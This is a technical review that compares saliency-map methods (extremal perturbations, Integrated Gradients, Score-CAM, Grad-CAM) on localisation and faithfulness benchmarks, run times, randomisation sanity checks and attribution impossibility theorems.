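| Seconds per map | 87.4 / 78.4 | 5.9 / 18.2 | 0.68 / 0.52 | 0.006 / 0.019 |

On ResNet-50, extremal perturbations put the largest share of their heat on the object (EBPG 63.2%), followed by Integrated Gradients (40.6%) and Score-CAM (35.6%). Score-CAM did best of the three on mIoU, Bbox, drop and increase. Integrated Gradients did worst on those four measures but took half a second per map.

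On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM performed about as well as the three methods in much less time, taking only 19 milliseconds. Its Bbox and mIoU scores were slightly higher than those of all three, its drop was within half a point of Score-CAM's, and its EBPG was three points below that of extremal perturbations. It did less well on VGG16, where its drop was ten points higher than Score-CAM's.

The order of the three was much the same on COCO, where objects are smaller and all the localisation scores are lower.

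| COCO 2014 | Extremal perturbations | Score-CAM | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBPG (%) | 25.7 / 27.5 | 12.6 / 12.6 | 14.0 / 14.4 | 23.8 / 25.3 |
| mIoU (%) | 12.8 / 13.6 | 15.5 / 16.4 | 7.1 / 7.2 | 15.0 / 17.9 |
| Bbox (%) | 24.9 / 27.0 | 27.8 / 29.3 | 14.5 / 14.5 | 29.0 / 32.4 |
| Increase (%) | 41.3 / 45.7 | 49.3 / 47.3 | 34.1 / 32.2 | 40.3 / 48.4 |

With ResNet-50, the drop on COCO was 35.1% for Score-CAM, 36.2% for extremal perturbations and 55.4% for Integrated Gradients. The increase values are surprisingly high. Hiding 85% of the photograph raised the class score for nearly half of Score-CAM's maps. This may be because many maps explain classes with low scores, which can easily rise when the rest of the scene is hidden.

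Score-CAM's drop was no longer low on a very different kind of image. Sattarzadeh and colleagues also trained a ResNet-101 to classify defects in photographs of steel and tested six methods on it, but not extremal perturbations or Integrated Gradients. Score-CAM's drop was 64.3%, about the same as Grad-CAM++ (64.1%) and RISE (63.3%), and its increase was the second lowest of the six.

### Why different metrics favour different methods

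Extremal perturbations do well on EBPG because their maps are close to zero over most of the image. Sattarzadeh and colleagues don't specify whether they scored the sum of four masks that Fong and colleagues used for the pointing game or the single 10% mask that TorchRay returns by default. They may have scored four masks, because the 78-second run time works out at 24 milliseconds per step for four searches of 800 steps, close to the 19 milliseconds Grad-CAM took for its single forward and backward pass. One search would work out at 98 milliseconds per step.

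Either version leaves little heat outside a small region, which helps EBPG but can hurt the Bbox score. If an object fills 40% of a photograph and the mask covers half of the object and nothing else, EBPG is 100%. The Bbox score counts the map's top 40% of pixels, so it also includes another 20% of the image from outside the mask, where the map's values are almost equal. If the order there is random, a quarter of those extra pixels fall on the object, and the Bbox score is 62.5%.

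With an EBPG of 63%, more than a third of the heat still falls outside the object. *What You See is What You Classify* (2022) compared maps by eye, also with ResNet-50 on VOC, and found that extremal perturbations sometimes highlighted several areas that were hard to relate to any class in the photograph. The paper promotes a rival method and doesn't count these cases, but its description is consistent with the numbers.

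On ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients scored five points higher than Score-CAM on EBPG but 25 points lower on Bbox. A few very strong pixels on the object may be raising its EBPG. Scattered pixels probably also explain much of its 66% drop, because in that test the network receives 15% of the photograph as isolated dots.

Extremal perturbations had the worst average drop on ResNet-50 in the Opti-CAM paper, which may have been because their small masks hid more of the photograph. The drop results here support that explanation, although the two papers used different photographs. With the same area visible for every method, extremal perturbations had a drop of 39.4%, only four points worse than Score-CAM and better than Grad-CAM++ (41.8%).

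### Why did Score-CAM lose its lead on EBPG?

Score-CAM scored higher than Grad-CAM on EBPG in its own paper, but lower on VOC. The paper tested VGG16 on ImageNet, where Score-CAM was 15.6 points ahead of Grad-CAM and 19 points ahead of Integrated Gradients. On VOC, it was 9 points behind Grad-CAM with VGG16 and 25 points behind with ResNet-50, where it also scored below Integrated Gradients.

Score-CAM and Grad-CAM have almost the same Bbox score on ResNet-50 (60.0% and 60.3%), so they rank pixels on the object about equally well for the same photographs. Most of the difference in EBPG therefore probably comes from how high the maps' values are in the background, not from where the maps peak.

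Suppose an object fills 30% of a photograph, and 80% of a map's total value is an even haze over the whole image. If 60% of the remaining value lies on the object, EBPG is

0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 60% = 36%.

Subtracting the haze raises EBPG to 60% without changing the order of any pixels. These made-up numbers are close to the ResNet-50 scores of Score-CAM and Grad-CAM. Score-CAM's all-positive weights make such a haze likely. If Wang and colleagues subtracted each map's minimum and Sattarzadeh and colleagues didn't, that difference alone could explain much of the reversal. Neither paper describes this step for its EBPG test, so this explanation is an inference.

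The photographs also differ, though this is probably not the main reason. Wang and colleagues chose ImageNet photographs with a single box, while many VOC photographs contain several classes, some of which the network scores low. Score-CAM can have difficulty separating a low-scoring class from the others, so its map may highlight the wrong object. But heat on the wrong object should also lower the Bbox score, and Score-CAM's Bbox score was good.

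The networks and layers may also have contributed. The two versions of VGG16 have the same basic design, but one was trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes and the other on 20 VOC classes. Wang and colleagues prefer the last convolutional layer for Score-CAM, whereas Sattarzadeh and colleagues don't say which layer they used. SISE takes its maps from pooling layers. If Sattarzadeh and colleagues did the same for Score-CAM on VGG16, its last maps would have 7 × 7 cells instead of 14 × 14.

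None of these explanations has been tested directly. The simplest test would be to compute EBPG for the same Score-CAM maps with and without subtracting the minimum, on both sets of photographs. Two follow-ups to Score-CAM, *SS-CAM* (2020) and *IS-CAM* (2020), repeated the EBPG test, but on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and against other CAM methods, so they can't show whether the lead holds on VOC. In *SS-CAM*, the new method beat the others on two of three networks, by margins the paper calls small.

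### How long does each method take?

Sattarzadeh and colleagues measured run times on a Tesla T4 graphics card and averaged them over 100 photographs. Score-CAM took three times as long on ResNet-50 as on VGG16, mainly because ResNet-50 has more channels to test. Extremal perturbations took over a minute on either network.

These speed differences matter most when a researcher needs thousands of maps. The VOC test set requires about 7,600 maps, one for each labelled class in each photograph. At the ResNet-50 speeds above, one GPU would need a little over an hour for Integrated Gradients, 1.6 days for Score-CAM and 7 days for extremal perturbations. On COCO, extremal perturbations would take more than 100 days.

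In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) measured 32 seconds for extremal perturbations, with four areas and 800 steps each, and 0.2 seconds for Integrated Gradients with 50 steps. Both methods took less than half as long as in the SISE paper, but the ratio between their times was similar, at about 160 to 1 compared with 150 to 1 in the SISE paper.

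Score-CAM's relative speed is much less certain. It was about 950 times slower than Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 in the SISE paper and about 80 times slower in the Group-CAM paper. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found it only about eight times slower than gradient-based CAM methods. Different networks account for some of this variation, and the number of masked photographs that the software processes at once probably accounts for some too. Score-CAM was slower in all three papers, but the ratio will probably differ on another computer.

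### How much weight can the SISE study bear?

These results come from the paper that introduced SISE, a competitor to the other methods it tested. SISE came first on four of the five accuracy measures on VOC with ResNet-50, with an EBPG of 66.1%, a Bbox score of 61.6%, a drop of 30.9% and an increase of 40.2%. Researchers tend to spend more effort on getting their own method to work. This bias matters less for the order of the three older methods, since the researchers had no obvious reason to favour one over another.

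The missing settings are a bigger problem. Sattarzadeh and colleagues don't give the reference input or number of steps for Integrated Gradients, the areas for extremal perturbations, or the weighting for Score-CAM. They may have used library defaults, but they don't say so. Defaults would probably have been adequate for extremal perturbations, because Nourelahi and colleagues tried eight sets of areas on each of 12 networks and the default set did best on ten. Score-CAM is a greater concern because popular libraries compute its weights in different ways.

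The tables have no error bars, but with 4,952 VOC photographs, the sampling error of an average percentage is at most about 0.7 points. The large gaps on EBPG and Bbox are therefore not due to chance, while Score-CAM's 0.4-point lead over Grad-CAM on drop could be. The VOC figures for extremal perturbations are averages of three runs because the search is partly random, but the paper doesn't report how much the runs differed.

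A few numbers also look like copying errors. Integrated Gradients has the same Bbox score on COCO, 14.54%, with both networks. Grad-CAM++ has the highest mIoU on COCO with VGG16 but a Bbox score of only 20.5%, although the two measures usually rank methods similarly. The printed formula for increase adds 1 for every rise in score and subtracts 1 for every fall, which would make all the reported VOC values negative. The published figures are presumably just the percentage of cases in which the score rose.

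Two later papers from the same group repeat results from the SISE paper, so the three papers provide only one set of evidence about the older methods. *ADA-SISE* (Sudhakar, Sattarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) presents a faster version of SISE that automatically chooses which activation maps to test, and compares it only with SISE and extremal perturbations. Its scores and run times for extremal perturbations match those in the SISE paper to the last digit, and the set-up was the same, so these are the same measurements printed again. Sattarzadeh and colleagues' paper on Integrated Grad-CAM likewise repeats the exact VOC scores for Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++.

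### Extremal perturbations and Integrated Gradients on 12 networks

Nourelahi and colleagues independently tested nine methods, including Extremal Perturbations and Integrated Gradients but not Score-CAM, on 12 CNNs trained on ImageNet. Five were ordinary networks of different designs, and another five had the same designs but used *adversarial training*, which trains a network with images altered to fool it so that it becomes harder to fool. The last two were ResNet-50s trained on both ordinary and altered images.

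The table gives their results for 2,000 photographs that the networks classified correctly, averaged over the first ten CNNs. Each photograph had one box, covering at most half the image. "Box match" is the share of maps whose bright region gives a box that overlaps the true one with an intersection over union above 0.5. The ± values show the spread between networks. "Mask" is the 2017 predecessor of extremal perturbations.

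| Method | Pointing game (%) | Box match (%) | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal perturbations | 89.7 ± 2.1 | 59.1 ± 2.5 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 82.2 ± 4.8 | 45.0 ± 4.2 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Grad-CAM | 85.3 ± 10.2 | 62.3 ± 14.2 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| RISE | 91.4 ± 1.9 | 56.7 ± 7.0 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Mask | 70.1 ± 3.5 | 31.6 ± 3.1 | 0.56 | 0.08 |

Extremal perturbations scored better than Integrated Gradients on both localisation measures and on insertion, and worse only on deletion. This is consistent with the SISE results and with the tendency of deletion to give better scores to scattered pixels. The comparison with Mask also shows a large improvement in localisation from 2017 to 2019 across many networks.

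Results for extremal perturbations varied little between networks, while those for Grad-CAM varied a lot. Adversarial training significantly improved localisation for the gradient-based methods, which include Integrated Gradients, but made no significant difference for the mask-based ones. The gap between extremal perturbations and Integrated Gradients therefore depends partly on how the network was trained.

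On another 2,000 photographs, chosen at random whether or not the networks classified them correctly, extremal perturbations had the best average rank of the eight methods that work on all the networks. On the correctly classified ones, Grad-CAM and RISE tied for first and extremal perturbations came third. Nourelahi and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM because it is much faster. They tested nine methods, none newer than 2019, so their data can't support their suggestion that dozens of newer methods are no better than Grad-CAM in general.

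The study also measured how far the metrics agree. Across all maps, the pointing game and the box match had a rank correlation of 0.82. Their correlations with insertion and deletion lay between −0.10 and 0.18, so a method's localisation score barely predicted its insertion or deletion score. These correlations are weak partly because the study mixed different networks. Insertion and deletion scores largely follow the network's confidence, and adversarially trained networks are much less confident.

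### Score-CAM and Integrated Gradients under 11 faithfulness metrics

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, by Klein, Lüth and colleagues, presents LATEC, a large 2024 benchmark that covers a different pair of the three methods, Score-CAM and Integrated Gradients. It ranks 17 methods on 20 metrics but does not include extremal perturbations. Its tests on two-dimensional images used ImageNet, satellite images and retina scans, with ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0 (a newer CNN) and a transformer.

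Score-CAM and Integrated Gradients had similar mean ranks across the 11 faithfulness metrics (7.9 and 7.5), but their ranks on individual metrics differed widely.

| Faithfulness metric | Score-CAM (rank of 17) | Integrated Gradients (rank of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 13 | 1 |
| Insertion | 9 | 5 |
| Region perturbation | 2 | 6 |
| IROF | 1 | 6 |
| ROAD | 3 | 12 |

Score-CAM does better than Integrated Gradients on region perturbation and IROF (Iterative Removal of Features), which remove whole patches or segments of the image, and much better on ROAD. Integrated Gradients comes first on deletion, which removes individual pixels. This supports the earlier argument that its success on deletion is partly due to scattered holes. Integrated Gradients also beats Score-CAM on insertion, which is an exception to this pattern and contradicts the results of Nieradzik and colleagues.

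Klein and colleagues checked whether the metrics agreed about each method more than random rankings would. The 11 faithfulness metrics did so for Score-CAM in only one in nine combinations of network and dataset, and for Integrated Gradients in a third. A paper that uses one or two of these metrics can therefore rank Score-CAM among the best methods or among the worst.

Klein and colleagues' top recommendation is Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many reference inputs taken from the data. Its mean faithfulness rank was 5.9, so changing the reference input made more difference than switching between Integrated Gradients and Score-CAM. However, the ranks combine two CNNs and a transformer, and Klein and colleagues found that CAM methods change rank more than most between network types, so Score-CAM could rank quite differently on CNNs alone.

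### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer papers often leave out the slower methods. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues, who tested heatmaps on EfficientNets in 2026, dropped Score-CAM from their main comparison because of its run time. They also left out the metrics average drop and average increase because both have known flaws. These choices are sensible, but they mean that results on newer CNNs may not update the comparison between the three methods.

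Shu (2025), in *Spatial Information Bottleneck for Interpretable Image Classification*, trained classifiers with an added objective that discourages sensitivity to the background, then applied six existing explanation methods to them, including Score-CAM and Integrated Gradients. On ResNet-50, averaged over three datasets of birds, pets and dogs, the added objective raised mIoU by 0.89 points for Score-CAM and 0.03 points for Integrated Gradients.

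The faithfulness results were mixed. Averaged over the six methods and a plain gradient map, insertion improved in all 12 combinations of network and dataset, but deletion got worse in nine of them. The changes are small, and some of the experiments have no repeated runs, so the exact numbers should be given little weight.

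## Do the maps pass tests in which the right answer is known?

With an ordinary network and photograph, nobody knows the true attribution. If a map for "dog" highlights the grass, the method may be wrong, or the network may use the grass. Several research groups have therefore built tests in which they know part of the answer. They scramble the network's weights, cut its connections to part of the image, or generate inputs whose effect on the score they control. If a map then highlights something that can't affect the score, the method is wrong.

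### Replacing the learned weights with random ones

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the randomisation test. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a map that explains its decisions should change when random numbers replace those weights. The *cascading* version of the test randomises the output layer first, then the layer below it as well, and so on down to the input. Adebayo and colleagues ran this version in 17 stages on Inception v3, a CNN trained on ImageNet, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They also tested smaller networks on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

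Guided backpropagation failed, because its maps hardly changed even with no learned weights left. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. The result for Integrated Gradients depends on how the maps are compared. In one example, the outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of randomisation, and the rank correlation between the absolute values of the old and new maps also showed this similarity. When Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs, the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

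The outline survives because Integrated Gradients multiplies each average gradient by x_i − x′_i, the difference between the photograph and the reference input. This factor doesn't depend on the network. For a linear model with weights w, the map is (x − x′) · w, so random weights give a noisy copy of the photograph. (The paper prints half this value, which would violate completeness.)

The effect can be large. Suppose 80% of the pixels in a picture of a digit are black, and the reference is black too. Integrated Gradients then gives those pixels a value of zero for every network. If the other 20% get random values, maps from two networks still have a rank correlation of 0.98 when we compare absolute values, but 0 on average when we keep the signs.

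A second test randomises the labels instead of the weights. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise more than 95% of them. These networks did no better than chance on new images because they had learned nothing useful about what a digit looks like. The signs in their Integrated Gradients maps changed, but the digit remained clearly visible. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a real explanation.

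*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the weight test for Integrated Gradients on an Inception network. The rank correlation fell close to zero once the last layer was randomized and stayed there, which agrees with the 2018 result for signed maps. Integrated Gradients therefore depends on the learned weights, but displaying absolute values can hide this.

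The papers that introduced extremal perturbations and Score-CAM also include the weight test, but they show only a few example pictures and don't measure how much the maps change. Pictures are weak evidence for these methods. A search for a 10% mask returns a tidy patch on any network, trained or random, so only the patch's position can reveal a difference. With Score-CAM, randomising the layers after the last convolutional layer changes only the weights used to combine the activation maps. If the software computes those weights with a softmax of probabilities across channels, the heatmap is close to a plain average of the activation maps before and after randomisation, so it may barely change. Different versions of Score-CAM could therefore get different results.

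*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticizes the test itself, showing that its results depend on the images. If a picture contains only one object, a map can reasonably highlight that object for almost any network. The paper therefore uses pictures of two objects, such as a digit and a shape, with one network trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. On these pictures, guided backpropagation passed as well as the plain gradient did, so the paper concludes that this test gives no reason to prefer either method.

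Passing the test proves little. A method that returned new random noise every time would pass, because its maps would always change. According to the 2021 rerun, random weights can also make a network's gradients noisier, which alone would change a gradient-based map.

### Grids with separate classification heads

*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) develops a test that controls which parts of an image can affect the network's class score. The test builds on *GridPG*, an existing test that arranges four photographs of different classes in a 2 × 2 grid and evaluates a map for one of those classes. The map's GridPG score is the share of its positive values that falls on the photograph of that class, so a uniform map scores 0.25. The grids contain only photographs that the network classifies with at least 99% confidence.

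A correct map may still do poorly on GridPG, because the network takes the whole grid as input. If the grid contains two breeds of dog, fur in one photograph may raise the network's score for the breed in the other, and a map that highlights both may be correct.

In their stricter test, *DiFull*, the score for the top left photograph can't depend on the other three, because each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, the final part of the network that turns features into class scores. The bottom right photograph belongs to the same class as the top left one, so the test shows whether a method highlights everything that looks like the class or only what the network used.

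Rao and colleagues made 2,000 maps per method for each test, using VGG11 and ResNet-18, smaller relatives of VGG16 and ResNet-50. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) extended the study to seven CNNs, including VGG19 and ResNet-152, and found the same trends. Both versions include Integrated Gradients and Score-CAM, but not extremal perturbations. The scores are shown as box plots, so exact values are available for only some results.

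Integrated Gradients was close to perfect on DiFull. This follows from its definition, since pixels that can't affect a score have a gradient of zero everywhere along the path. It did badly on GridPG, where positive values were nearly as common outside the right photograph as inside it, giving a score not far above 0.25.

Score-CAM, by contrast, did worse on DiFull than on GridPG when applied at the last convolutional layer, because it highlighted both photographs of the repeated class. Grad-CAM also highlighted both. Score-CAM gives each activation map a single weight, so if a channel for fur is active on two dogs, a mask made from it keeps both visible. The mask can get a high score because of one dog, but the heatmap then shows both. A map that divides its heat equally between them scores 0.5.

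Extremal perturbations would probably do well on DiFull if the mask were small, because keeping a disconnected photograph sharp can't raise the score. A mask with a fixed area could still fail, because if it has to keep 40% of the grid, for example, at least 15% of the grid must come from photographs that have no effect on the score.

Rao and colleagues describe DiFull as a coarse check that any faithful method should pass, but that a poor method may pass too. DiFull doesn't test whether the map is right within the relevant photograph, so a map that highlighted only the sky above the dog would get a perfect score.

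### Comparing methods at the same layer

CAM methods normally explain only how the last layers of a network turn the final activation maps into a class score, whereas Integrated Gradients traces the score back to the pixels. Rao and colleagues argue that this gives CAM methods an easier task, so they ran every method at the input, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer.

Integrated Gradients can be run at a later layer by treating the activation maps as the input and enlarging the result to the size of the image. At the last convolutional layer, Integrated Gradients scored about as well as Grad-CAM on GridPG. For ResNets this is almost inevitable, because the gradient in every cell of map k is CAM's weight w_k divided by the number of cells, Z. With a reference of zero activations, the attributions in each cell add up to Σ w_k · A_k / Z, which is the Grad-CAM heatmap before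 the ReLU.

Score-CAM's advantage also depended on the layer. Rao and colleagues applied the CAM methods at the input, where all except Layer-CAM highlighted edges all over the grid. Their median GridPG score was below the 0.25 that a uniform map would score.

In the ordinary localisation results, Integrated Gradients scored far below Score-CAM and Grad-CAM on measures such as the Bbox score. Part of that gap probably comes from the layer each method uses rather than from how it assigns credit. However, moving Integrated Gradients to the last layer makes the map coarse, and the map then doesn't show how earlier layers used the pixels.

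### Smoothing Integrated Gradients

Rao and colleagues also computed Integrated Gradients at the input and blurred the map with a Gaussian. This raises the GridPG score because GridPG counts only positive values, and blurring first lets neighbouring positive and negative values cancel. Suppose pixels in the right photograph alternate between +3 and −1, and pixels in the other three alternate between +2 and −2. Each pair of pixels contributes 3 in the right photograph and 2 in each of the others, so the score is 3 / (3 + 2 + 2 + 2) = 0.33. After averaging each pair, the values are +1 in the right photograph and 0 in the others, so the score is 1.

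With a wide blur, Integrated Gradients beat Grad-CAM on GridPG for both VGG11 and VGG19, even though it explained the whole network. Its DiFull score fell slightly because the blur spread some heat across the borders between photographs. Blurring improved the GridPG score more than SmoothGrad did, and it needs no extra runs of the network.

The blurred maps also more often succeeded and failed on the same grids as Grad-CAM. The table shows the rank correlation between the two methods' GridPG scores on grids 448 pixels wide, with Grad-CAM at the last layer.

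| Standard deviation of the blur | VGG11 | ResNet-18 | VGG19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blur | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| 8 pixels | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 32 pixels | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| 64 pixels | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.44 |

These are correlations between scores, so they don't prove that the maps themselves look alike, although Rao and colleagues found that they often did.

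According to the 2023 paper, smoothing requires "no selection of hyperparameters", but the width of the blur affects the results in the table. The grid also suits a wide blur, because each photograph in it is 224 pixels wide and a blur of 32 pixels keeps most of the heat in the right cell. The same blur would spread much of the heat from a small object into the background.

The 2023 paper also gives a practical reason to care about implementation invariance. Integrated Gradients has this property, but layer-wise relevance propagation, the best method on GridPG, lacks it. When Rao and colleagues added a layer to a DiFull network without changing any of its outputs, one version of relevance propagation moved nearly all its heat to photographs that couldn't affect the score.

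### Heat in a part of the image the network can't see

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, found a similar fault in CAM methods using single images instead of grids. They modified VGG16 so that its first fully connected layer ignores the lower 9 of the 14 rows in the last activation maps. Each cell in the upper five rows responds to pixels beyond its corresponding patch of the image, so part of the lower image still affects the output. But the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, cannot affect it. The modified network still classified images reasonably well, with 66.5% accuracy on ImageNet compared with 71.5% for the same design without the modification.

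They then made 200 test images with an animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the hidden part. Half of the images were made by joining two ImageNet photographs, and an image generator produced the other half. They divided the size of the map in the hidden part, which should be 0, by the size of the whole map, measuring size as the square root of the sum of squared values.

| Method | Joined photographs (× 100) | Generated images (× 100) |
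|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 19.9 ± 10.3 | 18.5 ± 10.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 ± 13.4 | 21.6 ± 11.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 ± 8.1 | 28.5 ± 7.9 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 ± 7.9 | 32.0 ± 7.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0 | 0 |

Score-CAM did slightly better than Grad-CAM, but it still highlighted an animal in a part of the image hidden from the network. A score of 19.9 means that only 4% of the map's squared values are in the hidden part, not that a fifth of the heat is there. A uniform map would score 49.

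This again happens because Score-CAM gives each activation map a single weight. Taimeskhanov and colleagues define the method with a softmax across channels, which makes every weight positive, so any activity in the hidden part must appear in the heatmap.

HiResCAM avoids this by multiplying each cell's activation by that cell's own gradient, which is zero wherever the cell has no effect on the network's output. But its maps were blank over the lower 61% of the image, even though more than half of that area could affect the output.

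Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that Grad-CAM can be expected to make this error in a simple network with random weights and more than 20 filters. Real networks rarely ignore a fixed part of the image so completely. The fault should also matter less in ResNet-50, whose final layers treat every location alike. In VGG16 and other networks with fully connected layers, the same feature can matter more in one location than another, and a CAM heatmap can't show this.

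They didn't test extremal perturbations or Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients would give the hidden pixels exactly zero for the same reason as on DiFull.

### Patches with a known effect

In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) generate the input without changing the network. They start with random noise and adjust the pixels in a small patch until the patch has the desired effect on the network's output. They test extremal perturbations and Integrated Gradients, but not Score-CAM.

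In the *null feature* test, one patch raises the score for class A. A second patch raises the score for class B but leaves class A's score almost unchanged, whether or not the first patch is there. A map for class A should therefore not highlight the second patch. Two more tests check whether the map changes with the class. In the first, the image has one patch for each class, and the map should highlight the patch for the class being explained. In the second, the image has a patch for class A only, and the map for class B should not highlight it. In the *saturation* test, either of two patches is enough for the full score, and Khakzar and colleagues want a map to highlight both.

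| Test | Extremal perturbations | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null feature (lower is better) | 0.047 | 0.534 | 0.135 |
| Class change, two patches (lower is better) | 0.039 | 0.344 | 0.176 |
| Class change, one patch (lower is better) | 0.759 | 0.759 | 0.050 |
| Saturation (higher is better) | −0.680 | 0.212 | 0.243 |

Extremal perturbations did best of the nine methods on the null feature test and on the class change test with two patches. They did badly on the class change test with one patch, highlighting the patch for both classes. This is understandable, because a mask with a fixed area has to keep something even when the image contains no evidence for the class. The identical 0.759 for Integrated Gradients could be a coincidence or a copying error.

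The saturation score is the correlation, across many images, between the credit given to the two patches. Extremal perturbations scored −0.680, which means they usually picked one patch and left out the other, as a search for the smallest sufficient region should. Whether this is a failure depends on what the user wants to know, but the result confirms that a region outside the mask may be just as useful to the network as the one inside.

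The 0.534 for Integrated Gradients is consistent with its dummy axiom, under which an input that never affects the score gets zero attribution. Khakzar and colleagues checked the second patch only when it was fully present or fully absent, but Integrated Gradients also depends on how the score changes at intermediate strengths. For example, suppose the score is a · (1 + 4p(1 − p)), where a and p are the strengths of the first and second patches. For any a, the score is the same whether p is 0 or 1, but as both strengths rise together from 0 to 1, Integrated Gradients gives 5/3 to the first patch and −2/3 to the second. The test therefore favours methods that define importance by removing whole regions, as extremal perturbations do.

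Khakzar and colleagues argue that a method should be right for any input. That is fair for the axioms they test, but patches on a background of noise are very unlike photographs, and these gaps may be larger or smaller there. Their control over the patches was also imperfect, since removing a patch that should have had no effect changed the output by about 7% on average.

### What Integrated Gradients can't guarantee

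*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two conclusions users often draw from attributions are unsafe for any method that satisfies completeness and linearity, which includes Integrated Gradients. The first is that a positive attribution means increasing a pixel's value would raise the score, and the second is that an attribution of zero means changing the pixel would make no difference.

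Suppose a user looks at a pixel's attribution and answers a yes-or-no question about how the score responds to small changes in that pixel. *Sensitivity* is the rate of correct answers that the user can guarantee when the truth is yes, and *specificity* is the guaranteed rate when the truth is no. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 on both, so no way of reading the attribution can guarantee a better trade-off than guessing.

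An example with one pixel shows why. Suppose the pixel's value is 0.8 and the reference value is 0. Two networks behave identically near the photograph, where both give a score of 0.5 that rises with the pixel. The first network scores 0 at the reference, so completeness requires an attribution of +0.5. The second scores 1 at the reference, so its attribution is −0.5. A third network could score 0 at the reference and 0.5 at the photograph, and its attribution would be +0.5 even if its score fell as the pixel rose from 0.8. With many pixels, linearity allows the same argument for each pixel separately.

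The theorem needs two assumptions:

- The pixel can vary within a small range around its current value, and the reference lies outside that range.
- The family of possible networks is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple, piecewise linear behaviour outside it.

The first assumption usually holds with a black reference, except for pixels that are nearly black. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption. The result also applies to groups of pixels, so adding up attributions over a region doesn't avoid it.

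This worst-case result shows that the user will be misled on some networks, but not how often this happens with trained networks. For one very simple family of functions, Bilodeau and colleagues show that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the local slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten CNNs on each of three sets of small images, and tested whether attributions could be used to predict if raising a pixel's value would raise the output and if the pixel was among the 20% with the most effect. Integrated Gradients was close to random guessing at both.

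However, the same was true of every other method they tried on images, including the plain gradient, which is reliable for small enough changes according to their theory. They changed one pixel at a time by up to 10% of its range, and a single pixel rarely has much effect on a CNN. The image experiments are consistent with the theorem, but they don't show that Integrated Gradients is worse than simpler methods. On some tabular datasets, where the models were simpler, the plain gradient did much better than guessing.

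The theorem doesn't apply to extremal perturbations or Score-CAM, because neither is complete, but this doesn't make either method reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues discuss several mask-based methods, including the 2017 predecessor of extremal perturbations, and note that nobody has proved when these methods can be trusted.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a broader theorem on a different question. Its computer-checked proof shows that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete all at once when features are strongly correlated. The theorem applies whenever equally good models rely on different features, though the paper works out the consequences for decision trees and linear models, not for image heatmaps. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated too, so two equally accurate CNNs may well need different maps for the same photograph.

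To answer a specific question about a network, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input many times and recording the output. In one example, they ask whether a 5% change in the value of any of ten pixels, such as those in a watermark, changes the output by more than 1%. If there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change with the input, about 20,000 runs are enough to find such an effect more than 90% of the time with no false alarms.
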